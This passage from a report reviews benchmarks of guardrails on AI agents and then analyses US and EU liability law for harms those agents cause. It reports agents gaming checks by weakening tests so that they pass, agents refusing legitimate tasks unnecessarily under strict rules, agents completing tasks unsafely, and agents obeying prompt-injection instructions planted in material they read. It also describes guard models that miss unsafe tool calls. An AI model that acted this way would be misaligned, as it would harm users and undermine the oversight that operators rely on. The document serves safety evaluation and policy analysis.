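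That conclusion may be too harsh. In most of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden, so a run with a call is likely to be unsafe by definition. Making no call is the right response to a request for data the agent must not fetch. The researchers would need Claude's success rate on permitted requests to tell whether it was careful or merely inactive. They included permitted requests, and none of Claude's 648 runs on them triggered the rules against forbidden calls, but they didn't score whether the agent completed the work.

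### Agreement between the studies, and limits on comparing them

The studies that score safety and task success separately show that an agent can complete a task unsafely. In *AgentS4D*, 71 percent of completed runs were unsafe, as were about 38 percent in *ST-WebAgentBench*. Agents can also act safely without finishing the task, and how often this happens depends on how hard the tasks are. Agents left the task unfinished in 9 percent of the safe runs in *AgentS4D*, compared with 75 percent of GPT-5's safe runs on phones.

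These percentages can't be used to rank agents by safety, because the tests differ in their tasks, tools and definitions of harm. GPT-5, for example, has an unsafe rate of 53 percent in the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, while in *BeSafe-Bench* its rate is 75 percent on websites, 32 percent on phones and 70 percent on household tasks.

Li and colleagues count an action as unsafe only if it has an observable effect on the environment, while Cartagena and Teixeira also count attempts that a guardrail blocked. An agent whose forbidden calls were all blocked could therefore score as fully safe by the first standard and fully unsafe by the second.

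The unsafe rate also depends on which runs are counted. In the 6,560 runs of *AgentS4D*, it is 68 percent over all runs, 71 percent over completed runs and 76 percent when runs without confirmed exposure to the risk are excluded. In *OpenAgentSafety*, GPT-4o's rate is 36 percent over all runs and 66 percent over runs that reached the risk.

For reasons like these, Koch and Wellbrock did not pool benchmark scores in their review of 24 sources on agents, citing differences in task assumptions, reward design and units of measurement. Comparisons within one study are sounder, because all the agents face the same cases. In *AgentS4D*, for example, Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest unsafe rate of the five models in every harness.

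Even a sound comparison doesn't give a business its own rate of unsafe runs. If π is the share of runs that contain a risk, then:

overall unsafe rate = π × (unsafe rate on risky runs) + (1 − π) × (unsafe rate on ordinary runs)

If 1 percent of the shop's messages carried a planted risk and its agent were unsafe in 68 percent of those cases, those messages would add 0.68 percentage points to the agent's overall unsafe rate. The other 99 percent could add far more or almost nothing, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the agents on tasks without a planted risk.

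## What happens when a guardrail is added to an agent

The most direct way to measure a guardrail's effect is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, scoring safety and task success each time. This can show what the agent does after the guard model's verdict, which the model's accuracy on single messages can't. Suppose a check stops the refund agent from paying $480 for the kettle. The agent might correct the amount to $48, propose $480 again, try a different tool or give up. A test of single verdicts would count each of these outcomes as one correct block.

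When every task has a run with the guardrail and a run without it, the effect on safe completions is a subtraction:

change in safe completions = runs repaired − good runs spoiled

A run counts as repaired if it is unsafe or unfinished without the guardrail but safe and complete with it. If the guardrail stops an unsafe run but the task isn't completed, it prevents harm, but the run doesn't count as repaired.

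### Accurate verdicts, nearly the same outcomes

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer, first on single actions and then on whole tasks. In the single-action test, a guard model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate, matching the human labels on 79.9 percent of 324 actions.

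Each of the 45 whole tasks starts from a harmless request, but the computer contains something the agent could damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser holds other history that the agent should keep. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete every task in its original version, before the hazard was added. When Gemini blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could propose up to two alternatives before the run ended.

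| Outcome of 45 tasks | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Done and safe | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Done but unsafe | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | Not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

Without the guardrail, the agent finished every task, but often unsafely, as in *AgentS4D*. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, so unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. It also stopped a run that had been safe, so the number of safe completions did not change. With so few tasks, the drop in unsafe completions could easily be chance.

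The 79.9 percent is an average over easy and hard actions. Two thirds of the 324 actions came from a model that the researchers had told to start a different task, which was unsafe in about half of those cases. That model was also Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which may have made those actions easier for Gemini to judge. Only 58 actions came from runs of the risky tasks themselves. Gemini judged 29 of these correctly, whereas labelling all 58 as allowed would have been correct for 31. The published scores also imply that Gemini labelled almost none of the 21 unsafe actions in this group as unsafe.

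During a task, a guardrail has to catch unsafe actions that look like progress on the user's request. Clearing a browser's history, for example, is unsafe only because of what else is in the history. A guard model can therefore be good at spotting actions unrelated to the task and still miss a careless way of doing the task.

### Fewer unsafe calls, with completion unchanged

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found a larger effect. They wrote 400 scenarios in five areas, including payments, health records and system administration, and ran each with four models under four conditions, for 6,400 runs in total.

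| Condition | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check on the agent's text | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Check on each tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Tool-call check, and the agent can revise its plan | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The share of safe runs rose from 89.4 to 92.9 percent. In each set of 1,600 runs, that means about 114 unsafe runs instead of about 170. The improvement over no guardrail is statistically significant for both tool-call conditions, but the differences among the three guardrails are small enough to be due to chance.

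The completion rate barely changed with the guardrail, but the rate itself is uncertain. The paper's text gives the rates in the table, while a chart caption gives a lower range of 34 to 38 percent. The lower figures might count scenarios in which the agent should do nothing, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figures are right, the agent is mostly safe but fails most of its tasks, and the flat completion rate shows only that the guardrail didn't make poor performance worse.

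The best place for the check depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a check on the text cut unsafe runs from 8.0 to 2.4 percent, while a check on tool calls cut them only to 6.8 percent. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tool-call check worked better, with 5.6 percent of runs unsafe compared with 8.8 percent under the text check.

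In a separate experiment on written answers, one kind of guardrail had a clear drawback. The researchers tried three ways of fixing 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a scale of their own, which covers qualities such as privacy, fairness and reliability. An LLM judge then rated how useful the results were, from 1 to 5.

| Response to a failing answer | Answers that then passed | Usefulness |
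|---|---|---|
| Block it and let the model try again, with no reason given | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Return the criticism to the model that wrote it | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a safety-tuned model rewrite it | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers had a usefulness of 4.70, so rewriting reduced it by 22.3 percent. Rewriting replaces the answer the user asked for, whereas a tool-call check leaves most harmless runs alone. In the agent experiment, the check raised a false alarm only 2.2 percent of the time. The two experiments also measure different things, since an answer can become less useful without a task failing.

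All three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the RAIL Guard software. The company's own evaluator determined which answers passed and also supplied criticism to the rewriting model. The 96.9 percent therefore measures how well the rewriter satisfied the company's own test, and people have not yet checked whether they agree with the test's scores.

### Instructions in the prompt and checks during the run

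A developer could also try to prevent mistakes by adding instructions to the agent's prompt, which is cheaper than checking every call. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Its agents run on software frameworks that companies use to build real agents. In 182 of the scenarios, something goes wrong, such as a tool returning an error, incomplete data or planted instructions. A run passes only if both the tool calls and the final answer are correct.

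The guardrail checks for mistakes more than for harm. Before each tool call, it checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can try up to two more times. If the last try also fails, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

Safety instructions in the prompt changed the overall score by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, depending on the model. The guardrail raised it by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than the instructions did for all six models. The instructions helped strong models least. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 0.4 points from them.

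Without the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With it, 30 of the failures became passes and 2 of the passes became failures, which raised the pass rate from 74.0 to 78.8 percent. If these changes were due to chance alone, the two kinds would be about equally common, so 30 against 2 is good evidence that the guardrail had a real effect.

The size of that effect is less certain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrail's checks and judged the results. The guarded agent may have gained partly because the checker and the judge share standards. Human reviewers approved every scenario, though, and human labels matched the judge's on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the authors work at Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks in the benchmark, but they tested the guardrail in a competing framework.

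Instructions can help a weaker agent considerably. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) draws 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. The paper calls these rules guardrails, but they only add text to the prompt and can't block anything. The agent was Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and each of the 100 test tasks included a step meant to provoke bad behaviour. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, and successful completions rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent.

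Assuming no run was both abnormal and successful, the share of runs that were neither rose from about 9 to 38 percent. Dai and Wang name unnecessary refusal as the main drawback of the rules, and such refusals would account for many of these runs. With the rules, the agent behaved abnormally less often and succeeded more often, but in many runs it apparently left the task undone instead of behaving abnormally.

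### Blocking, explaining, correcting and asking

What the harness does after a guardrail objects can matter as much as the verdict. Mou and colleagues used one guard model in two ways. In one version, a detected attack ended the run. In the other, the agent received the guard's explanation and could continue. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, a test in which the material an agent reads contains planted instructions:

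| Agent | After an objection | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guardrail | 56% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Run ends | 1% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Agent gets an explanation | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guardrail | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Run ends | 1% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Agent gets an explanation | 2% | 43% |

Both versions stopped nearly all attacks, but the version that ended the run also abandoned the user's task. That version had an additional filter on incoming text, which may account for some of its losses. Mou and colleagues report that, across all their tests, explanations cut harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average and raised completion of harmless tasks under attack by about 10 percent.

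That improvement occurs because the explanation returns the agent to the user's request after planted instructions have diverted it. The results therefore don't show that a guardrail helps an agent that isn't under attack. Both agents are also old, and a current agent might ignore more of the planted instructions without help.

The detail in the guard's feedback also mattered. In another set of attacks, 87 percent succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B without a guardrail, 26 percent when the model received only a safety rating, and 7 percent when it received the guard's full analysis. The share of users' tasks it completed rose from 52 to 58 percent with the full analysis but hardly changed with the rating alone.

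*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a guardrail's refusals helps agents complete ordinary customer-service tasks. The researchers translated the enforceable parts of the τ²-bench policies into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks each. Unguarded agents completed 72.7 percent of the tasks. A guardrail that only refused forbidden calls lowered this to 68.9 percent. When the guardrail also named the broken rule and gave a hint, agents completed 70.9 percent, which is not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

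No forbidden call went through with the guardrail on, whereas the unguarded agents made at least 33 that changed a record. The number of blocked calls greatly overstates the harm prevented. When the guardrail refused calls without explanation, it blocked 983, partly because agents often repeated a call that it had just refused. One small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. When refusals came with explanations, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions.

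Agents rarely recovered after an action was denied, even when the denial came with an explanation. They met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1 percent of denials with an explanation and 5.5 percent of those without one. Some of the other denied actions should never be carried out, so a low recovery rate is not always a failure.

The same experiment shows how much chance can affect such comparisons. The largest model did worse with explanations (71.2 percent) than with bare refusals (75.9 percent). It solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed with explanations. In 35 of those tasks, the guardrail never refused anything in the run with explanations, so the explanations can't have caused the failure.

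A guardrail could also correct the call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a denied call permissible. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call. In 64 of the 88, the change sent a refund back to the original payment method, as the refund agent's rule requires. The researchers ran the search on recorded denials after the agents had finished, so its effect on task success is unknown.

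When the right action depends on what the user wants, a guardrail can pause the action and ask the user. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested a personal assistant, Fo, with its guardrails on and off. Some tasks were designed to lead Fo into doing something the user had not agreed to, such as emailing a landlord the user was only complaining about. Fo avoided any violation in 94 percent of these runs with guardrails and 88 percent without. It completed 71 percent of its errands with guardrails and 70 percent without.

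The assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held them until the user answered. The simulated user in the test replied only slightly more often, 0.82 times per run instead of 0.77, but a real user may take hours to answer. When the user did want the action, the assistant carried it out correctly in 91 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent without guardrails.

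A privacy guardrail in the same assistant removed a detail that the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates, in most of the messages it changed. Some recipients therefore lacked information they needed, but the completion rate didn't reflect this because no graded result changed. Olieslagers and colleagues, who work for Wajo AI, the company that makes Fo, read every violation that the graders flagged and counted five clear harms without the guardrails and none with them.

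### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the guardrails' access to different information. The guard model in *OSGuard* judged one action from the current screen. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail reads the database and the history of the run, so it can check whether an order belongs to the customer and whether the customer has confirmed the change. But it checks only tool calls. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that cause harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded runs, compared with 41.0 percent of unguarded ones.

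Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for deciding whether a guardrail can enforce a rule during a run. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically? Can the system intervene early enough without defeating the task? Will the records show afterwards whether the rule held? The shop's $200 refund limit passes all four. A rule that the agent must treat customers fairly would fail on clarity, and a guardrail that tried to enforce it would probably block some legitimate refunds.

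False blocks also account for some of the differences. Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of the StepGuard model, one with a method that gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model judges less accurately. That version judged safe actions correctly more often than the ordinary one (78.4 percent versus 75.3) and unsafe actions slightly less often (86.4 percent versus 88.3). Small gains in accuracy on safe actions add up over the many checks in a run. With the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, completion rose from 85.3 to 90.7 percent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 66.7 percent on AgentDyn, a similar test, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3 percentage points on each.

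Explanations from an inaccurate guard can cause an agent to complete fewer tasks than it would with no guard. ShieldAgent caught 97 percent of unsafe calls on AgentDojo but also flagged many safe ones. When Mou and colleagues used it in place of their own guard, Qwen2.5-14B completed 26 percent of users' tasks, compared with 43 percent without any guardrail.

The same guardrail can also lower task completion by very different amounts on different tests. The better version of StepGuard lowered average completion on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by only 2.8 points compared with no guardrail. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, it lowered completion of the harmless tasks from 70.9 to 52.8 percent. A company that read only the first result would underestimate how much the guardrail lowers completion when legitimate requests closely resemble harmful ones.

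A strict policy can stop an agent from completing harmless tasks even if the guardrail applies it perfectly. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but change nothing. The success rate of attacks made through the user's own message fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, completion stayed at about 75 percent. Such a policy would prevent the refund agent from issuing any refunds, including proper ones.

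A guardrail has more mistakes to fix when the agent is weaker. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, the guardrail added 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which started with a higher score. In *OSGuard*, the agent already finished every task, so the guardrail could not raise completion.

A weak agent may be unable to use a guardrail's explanation of why an action was refused. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, received an explanation for each refusal and recovered 5 of its 276 denied actions. The largest, with 27 billion, recovered 10 of 58.

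## What liability rules make of a guardrail

The guardrails in these experiments made agents safer but rarely stopped every unsafe action. If an unsafe action gets through and harms someone, a court may have to decide who pays. It could be the developer, which builds the model or the agent, or the deployer, the business that uses the agent. If the shop rents its refund agent from a software company, the software company is the developer and the shop is the deployer.

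An injured person can bring several kinds of claim, and a guardrail affects each one differently. The table shows the general US pattern, though details vary by state.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What a tested guardrail can do | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | Defeat the claim | Recall and false blocks; response to known misses |
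| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | Weaken the claim, unless a better check was available | Safety and task success with and without the check |
| Failure to warn | The company left out a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk | Little, if the risk remains | Known misses and when the company found them |
| Strict liability | Usually a defect that caused the harm | Help to show there was no defect, but not excuse one | What the check did in the harmful run |
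| Deceptive claim | The company misled people about its safeguards | Help only if it works as described | Tests behind the claim; proof that the check ran |

### Negligence

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, the precautions a prudent party would have taken. According to a California Legislature analysis, people in the state are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

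A guardrail is a precaution, so it can defeat this claim if it was a reasonable one. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test, which compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

The earlier guardrail caught 95 harmful messages out of 10,000 and wrongly blocked 198 harmless ones. If each false block costs the shop $5, the total is $990. Ignoring running costs, the guardrail is worthwhile if the average harmful message it catches would have done more than about $10.42 of harm. Few courts would decide a case on this sum alone, but it shows why false blocks matter to the defence. A shop that let a harmful message through can use its records to argue that a stricter threshold would have blocked too many honest customers.

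Courts have few standards for judging such choices. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that courts struggle to define reasonable care without clear standards for building and deploying AI. Published tests of guard models could help, but results for the same guard vary so much that each side in a lawsuit could probably find a favourable study.

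The claimant must also show that the lack of care caused the harm, usually that this is more likely than not. Experiments with and without a guardrail can provide evidence. If u₀ is the unsafe rate without it and u₁ the rate with it, the share of unsafe runs it prevents is roughly:

(u₀ − u₁) / u₀

In *RAIL Guard*, the most effective guardrail cut unsafe runs from 10.6 to 7.1 percent, preventing about a third of them. On that evidence alone, the guardrail probably wouldn't have prevented a given unsafe run, so a victim's claim against a company that left it out could fail. In the tests by Mou and colleagues, a guardrail cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 56 to 1 percent, preventing about 98 percent of them. A victim of such an attack would have a much stronger claim. An expert could also replay the harmful run with the guardrail on, which would give better evidence than either average.

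The injured person's own mistakes can reduce the damages or rule them out. Haykel counts how many US jurisdictions follow each rule. For someone who loses $10,000, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Jurisdictions | Damages if 30% at fault | If 50% at fault | If 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault rules out damages | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Damages fall in proportion to fault | 12 states | $7,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
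| Same, but nothing from 50% fault | 10 states | $7,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Same, but nothing from 51% fault | 23 states | $7,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

South Dakota has its own rule. Haykel warns that developers may often be able to argue that users bear at least half the blame. An approval step could strengthen that argument if a user confirms a payment without reading the details. At the shop, however, an employee approves large refunds, so a careless approval would add to the shop's share of the fault, not the customer's.

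### Defective design and missing warnings

Product liability claims focus on the product's condition more than on the company's conduct. Haykel notes that US courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. That may be changing, since UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent cases that treat AI systems as products.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems under federal law. Under its test for defective design, which is typical, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't argue that an agent's surprising action was not part of the design.

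A guardrail can be the alternative design. Suppose the refund agent has a check on its replies but none on its refund tool, and it pays a customer's refund to a stranger's card. The customer could argue that a tool-call guardrail would have prevented the error, and OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool would support that argument. The developer might answer that the guardrail would also have stopped a lot of legitimate work, as StepGuard did on AgentHarm, but it would have no figures to support this if it had measured only safety.

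A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told buyers and users. Under the AI LEAD Act, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it. Suppose a vendor's own tests showed that its guard, like Qwen3Guard, missed nearly all the unsafe tool calls caused by planted instructions. If the vendor sold the guard for use with agents without disclosing this, the test results would be evidence against the vendor.

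A warning can also move responsibility from the developer to the deployer. OpenAI warns that a parallel input guardrail may trigger too late. That warning would help OpenAI defend itself, and it would count against a shop that ignored it and left its refund tool unprotected.

### Strict liability

Strict liability doesn't depend on whether the company was careful, but the claimant usually has to prove that the product was defective. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer that had "exercised all possible care" would still be liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect. A guardrail could help the developer show that the product was reasonably safe.

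A broader form of strict liability removes the need to prove a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. The bill exempts deployers and ordinary software developers. Developers could not use a guardrail's excellent test results as a defence, so the guardrail would help them only if it prevented the harm.

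### Promises about safeguards, and proof that a check ran

A company can also get into legal trouble over how it describes its guardrail. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be one basis for holding AI companies to account (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

Suppose the shop advertises that its guardrail catches 90 percent of unsafe messages, because it caught 36 of the 40 in its test. With so few messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 96 percent. The test also did not cover tool calls, yet a customer could easily take the advertisement to mean that the agent's actions are 90 percent safe.

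Under the AI LEAD Act, such a promise could also count as an express warranty. A developer would be liable, without proof of carelessness, if its product did not match a specific promise and the mismatch caused harm. Exaggerating a guardrail's recall could therefore create a legal claim that would not otherwise exist.

Even an accurate recall figure is misleading if the guardrail isn't running. Koch and Wellbrock discuss *Proof-of-Guardrail*, a proposal that addresses this problem, and explain that users may need evidence that a claimed guardrail ran before the system responded or acted. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the company making the claim usually controls the log.

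Attestation is a stronger kind of evidence. In one common form, the guardrail runs in a protected area of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it. The signature can also cover the guardrail's output. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published guardrail's fingerprint. If the company had swapped in a program that always returns "safe", the fingerprints would not match.

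Attestation can't prove that the verdict was right or that the harness followed it. An input guardrail could also have a valid signature for the opening message even though nothing checked the harmful refund call. For the refund agent, useful proof would identify the exact call, the policy version and the verdict, and show that the harness waited for the verdict before paying.

### When logs prove knowledge

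Records that help prove care can also prove that a company knew of a danger. Suppose the shop's evaluator finds in March that the agent has sent 12 customers' addresses to strangers. If the shop fixes the fault and tests the agent again, the records are good evidence of care. If it does nothing and the agent sends a thirteenth address to a stranger in June, the same records prove that the shop had known of the problem for three months.

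A guardrail that only logs violations, like the one in the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, is particularly risky in this respect because it produces evidence of danger without preventing harm. A company may have a good reason to run one for a while, such as measuring false blocks before it starts blocking, but that reason becomes less convincing the longer serious violations keep appearing in the logs.

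Not testing is a poor way to avoid the problem, because a company can also be negligent about risks it should have foreseen. Claimants may also get better access to records. The AI AGENT Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would require certain agents that act for users on large online platforms to record their actions in real time and make those records available to the user, according to DLA Piper (2026).

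### California bars the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If the refund agent sends money to the wrong person, neither the shop nor the developer can avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

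The law doesn't make either company automatically liable. The claimant has to establish negligence or another claim, and defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A guardrail's records are relevant to all three. For example, careful tests that found no sign of a failure would support the shop's argument that it couldn't have foreseen the failure, but a log of the same failure a month earlier would undermine that argument.

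The records can also help a court divide the fault between developer and deployer. If the shop attached its own Microsoft guardrail to the agent and so lost a control the developer had set on the model, the configuration history would be evidence against the shop. If the developer had never documented that this could happen, it might bear more of the blame.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in other states that would hold companies liable for financial losses from misleading information their customer-service bots give. An output-safety check that looks only for harmful content would offer little protection against such claims, since a polite, harmless-looking reply can still misstate the refund policy.

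### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* reports. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, a date that EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* also gives. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December.

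The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A guardrail can help a product meet that standard, but the effort of building it is no defence if the product falls short.

The company that makes the guardrail can be liable too. When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A miss would therefore count against a guard model sold for that purpose, though it would not necessarily make the model defective. If the developer built the guard into an agent and a fault in the guard made the agent defective, the developer and the guard's maker could both be liable. The guard's maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the agent's design, for example if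 the developer attached the guard where it could not check payments.

A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This is an objective test, so the developer's own failure to find a weakness is not enough. If published research had already shown that a guard misses most unsafe tool calls in a certain situation, the defence would probably fail. The test also covers knowledge that emerges after the sale, for as long as the manufacturer controls the software, and the manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide necessary safety updates. Releasing a better guard model does not by itself make the old one defective.

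If an outsider plants instructions that exploit a defect in the agent, the company must still compensate the victim in full, although it may be able to recover money from the attacker under national law. The victim's own fault can reduce the compensation.

Poor records can hurt a company's defence. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to rebut the presumption. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

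The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. A family could claim compensation if an agent deleted its photo archive. A customer whose $48 refund went to a stranger would have lost only money, and would have to rely on other national law, such as contract law.

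Using an agent doesn't make the shop liable under the directive. But the shop could count as the manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, presented it as its own product, or substantially modified it. Removing the developer's guardrail might be a substantial modification if it changed how the agent performed, increased the risk, and wasn't covered in the developer's original risk assessment.

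### Proposals in the US Congress

None of the four main liability proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026. They differ most in whether reasonable care protects a company.

| Proposal | Status | Who would be liable | Effect of reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Mainly developers | Defeats some claims but not strict liability |
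| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Developers and operators, for hacking | Reasonable safeguards protect developers |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers | No defence |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers, for unintended actions against third parties | Possibly no defence |

The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. It would allow claims based on a lack of care as well as strict liability claims for defects. The bill does not tell companies which safety steps to take, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A court would therefore have to decide whether a particular guardrail was adequate. Complying with a safety regulation would count in the developer's favour but would not rule out a defect.

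The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make deployers liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Under the bill, a change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk would not count as a substantial modification, so a deployer could add a guardrail without becoming liable as a developer. A deployer could still be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

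The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. Hawley's release, *Senators Hawley, Murphy Announce Bipartisan AI Agent Accountability Act* (Targeted News Service, 2026), describes the bill as "announced", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

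A test that reveals an agent's hacking ability proves that the developer knew about it, but the developer is liable only if it also lacked reasonable safeguards. It therefore has less reason to avoid testing, provided it acts on the results. The main dispute would be over which safeguards count as reasonable, and evidence that a check covered the agent's tool calls would probably matter more than the check's recall on chat messages.

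Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is much less favourable to developers. It is a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A guardrail could reduce the number of claims, but a developer could not defeat a claim by using the guardrail to prove care.

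The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This liability may apply even when a developer took reasonable care, because a careful developer's agent can still take unintended actions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft could displace rules such as AB 316.

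### Fault, strict liability and safe harbours

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage an agent causes, or how careful developers must be.

Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking law requires intent. If an agent breaks into a computer system without being told to, its developer and deployer may not have intended the break-in, and the agent isn't a legal person. A negligence claim would also fail if both companies had taken reasonable care. AB 316 doesn't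 close this gap, because it removes a defence without creating a new claim.

The case for fault-based rules is that they reward precautions. A company that tests its guardrail, fixes known misses and keeps good records has a defence that a careless competitor lacks. These rules also seem fairer because they don't blame a developer for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. Their drawback is that the victim bears the loss when everyone was careful.

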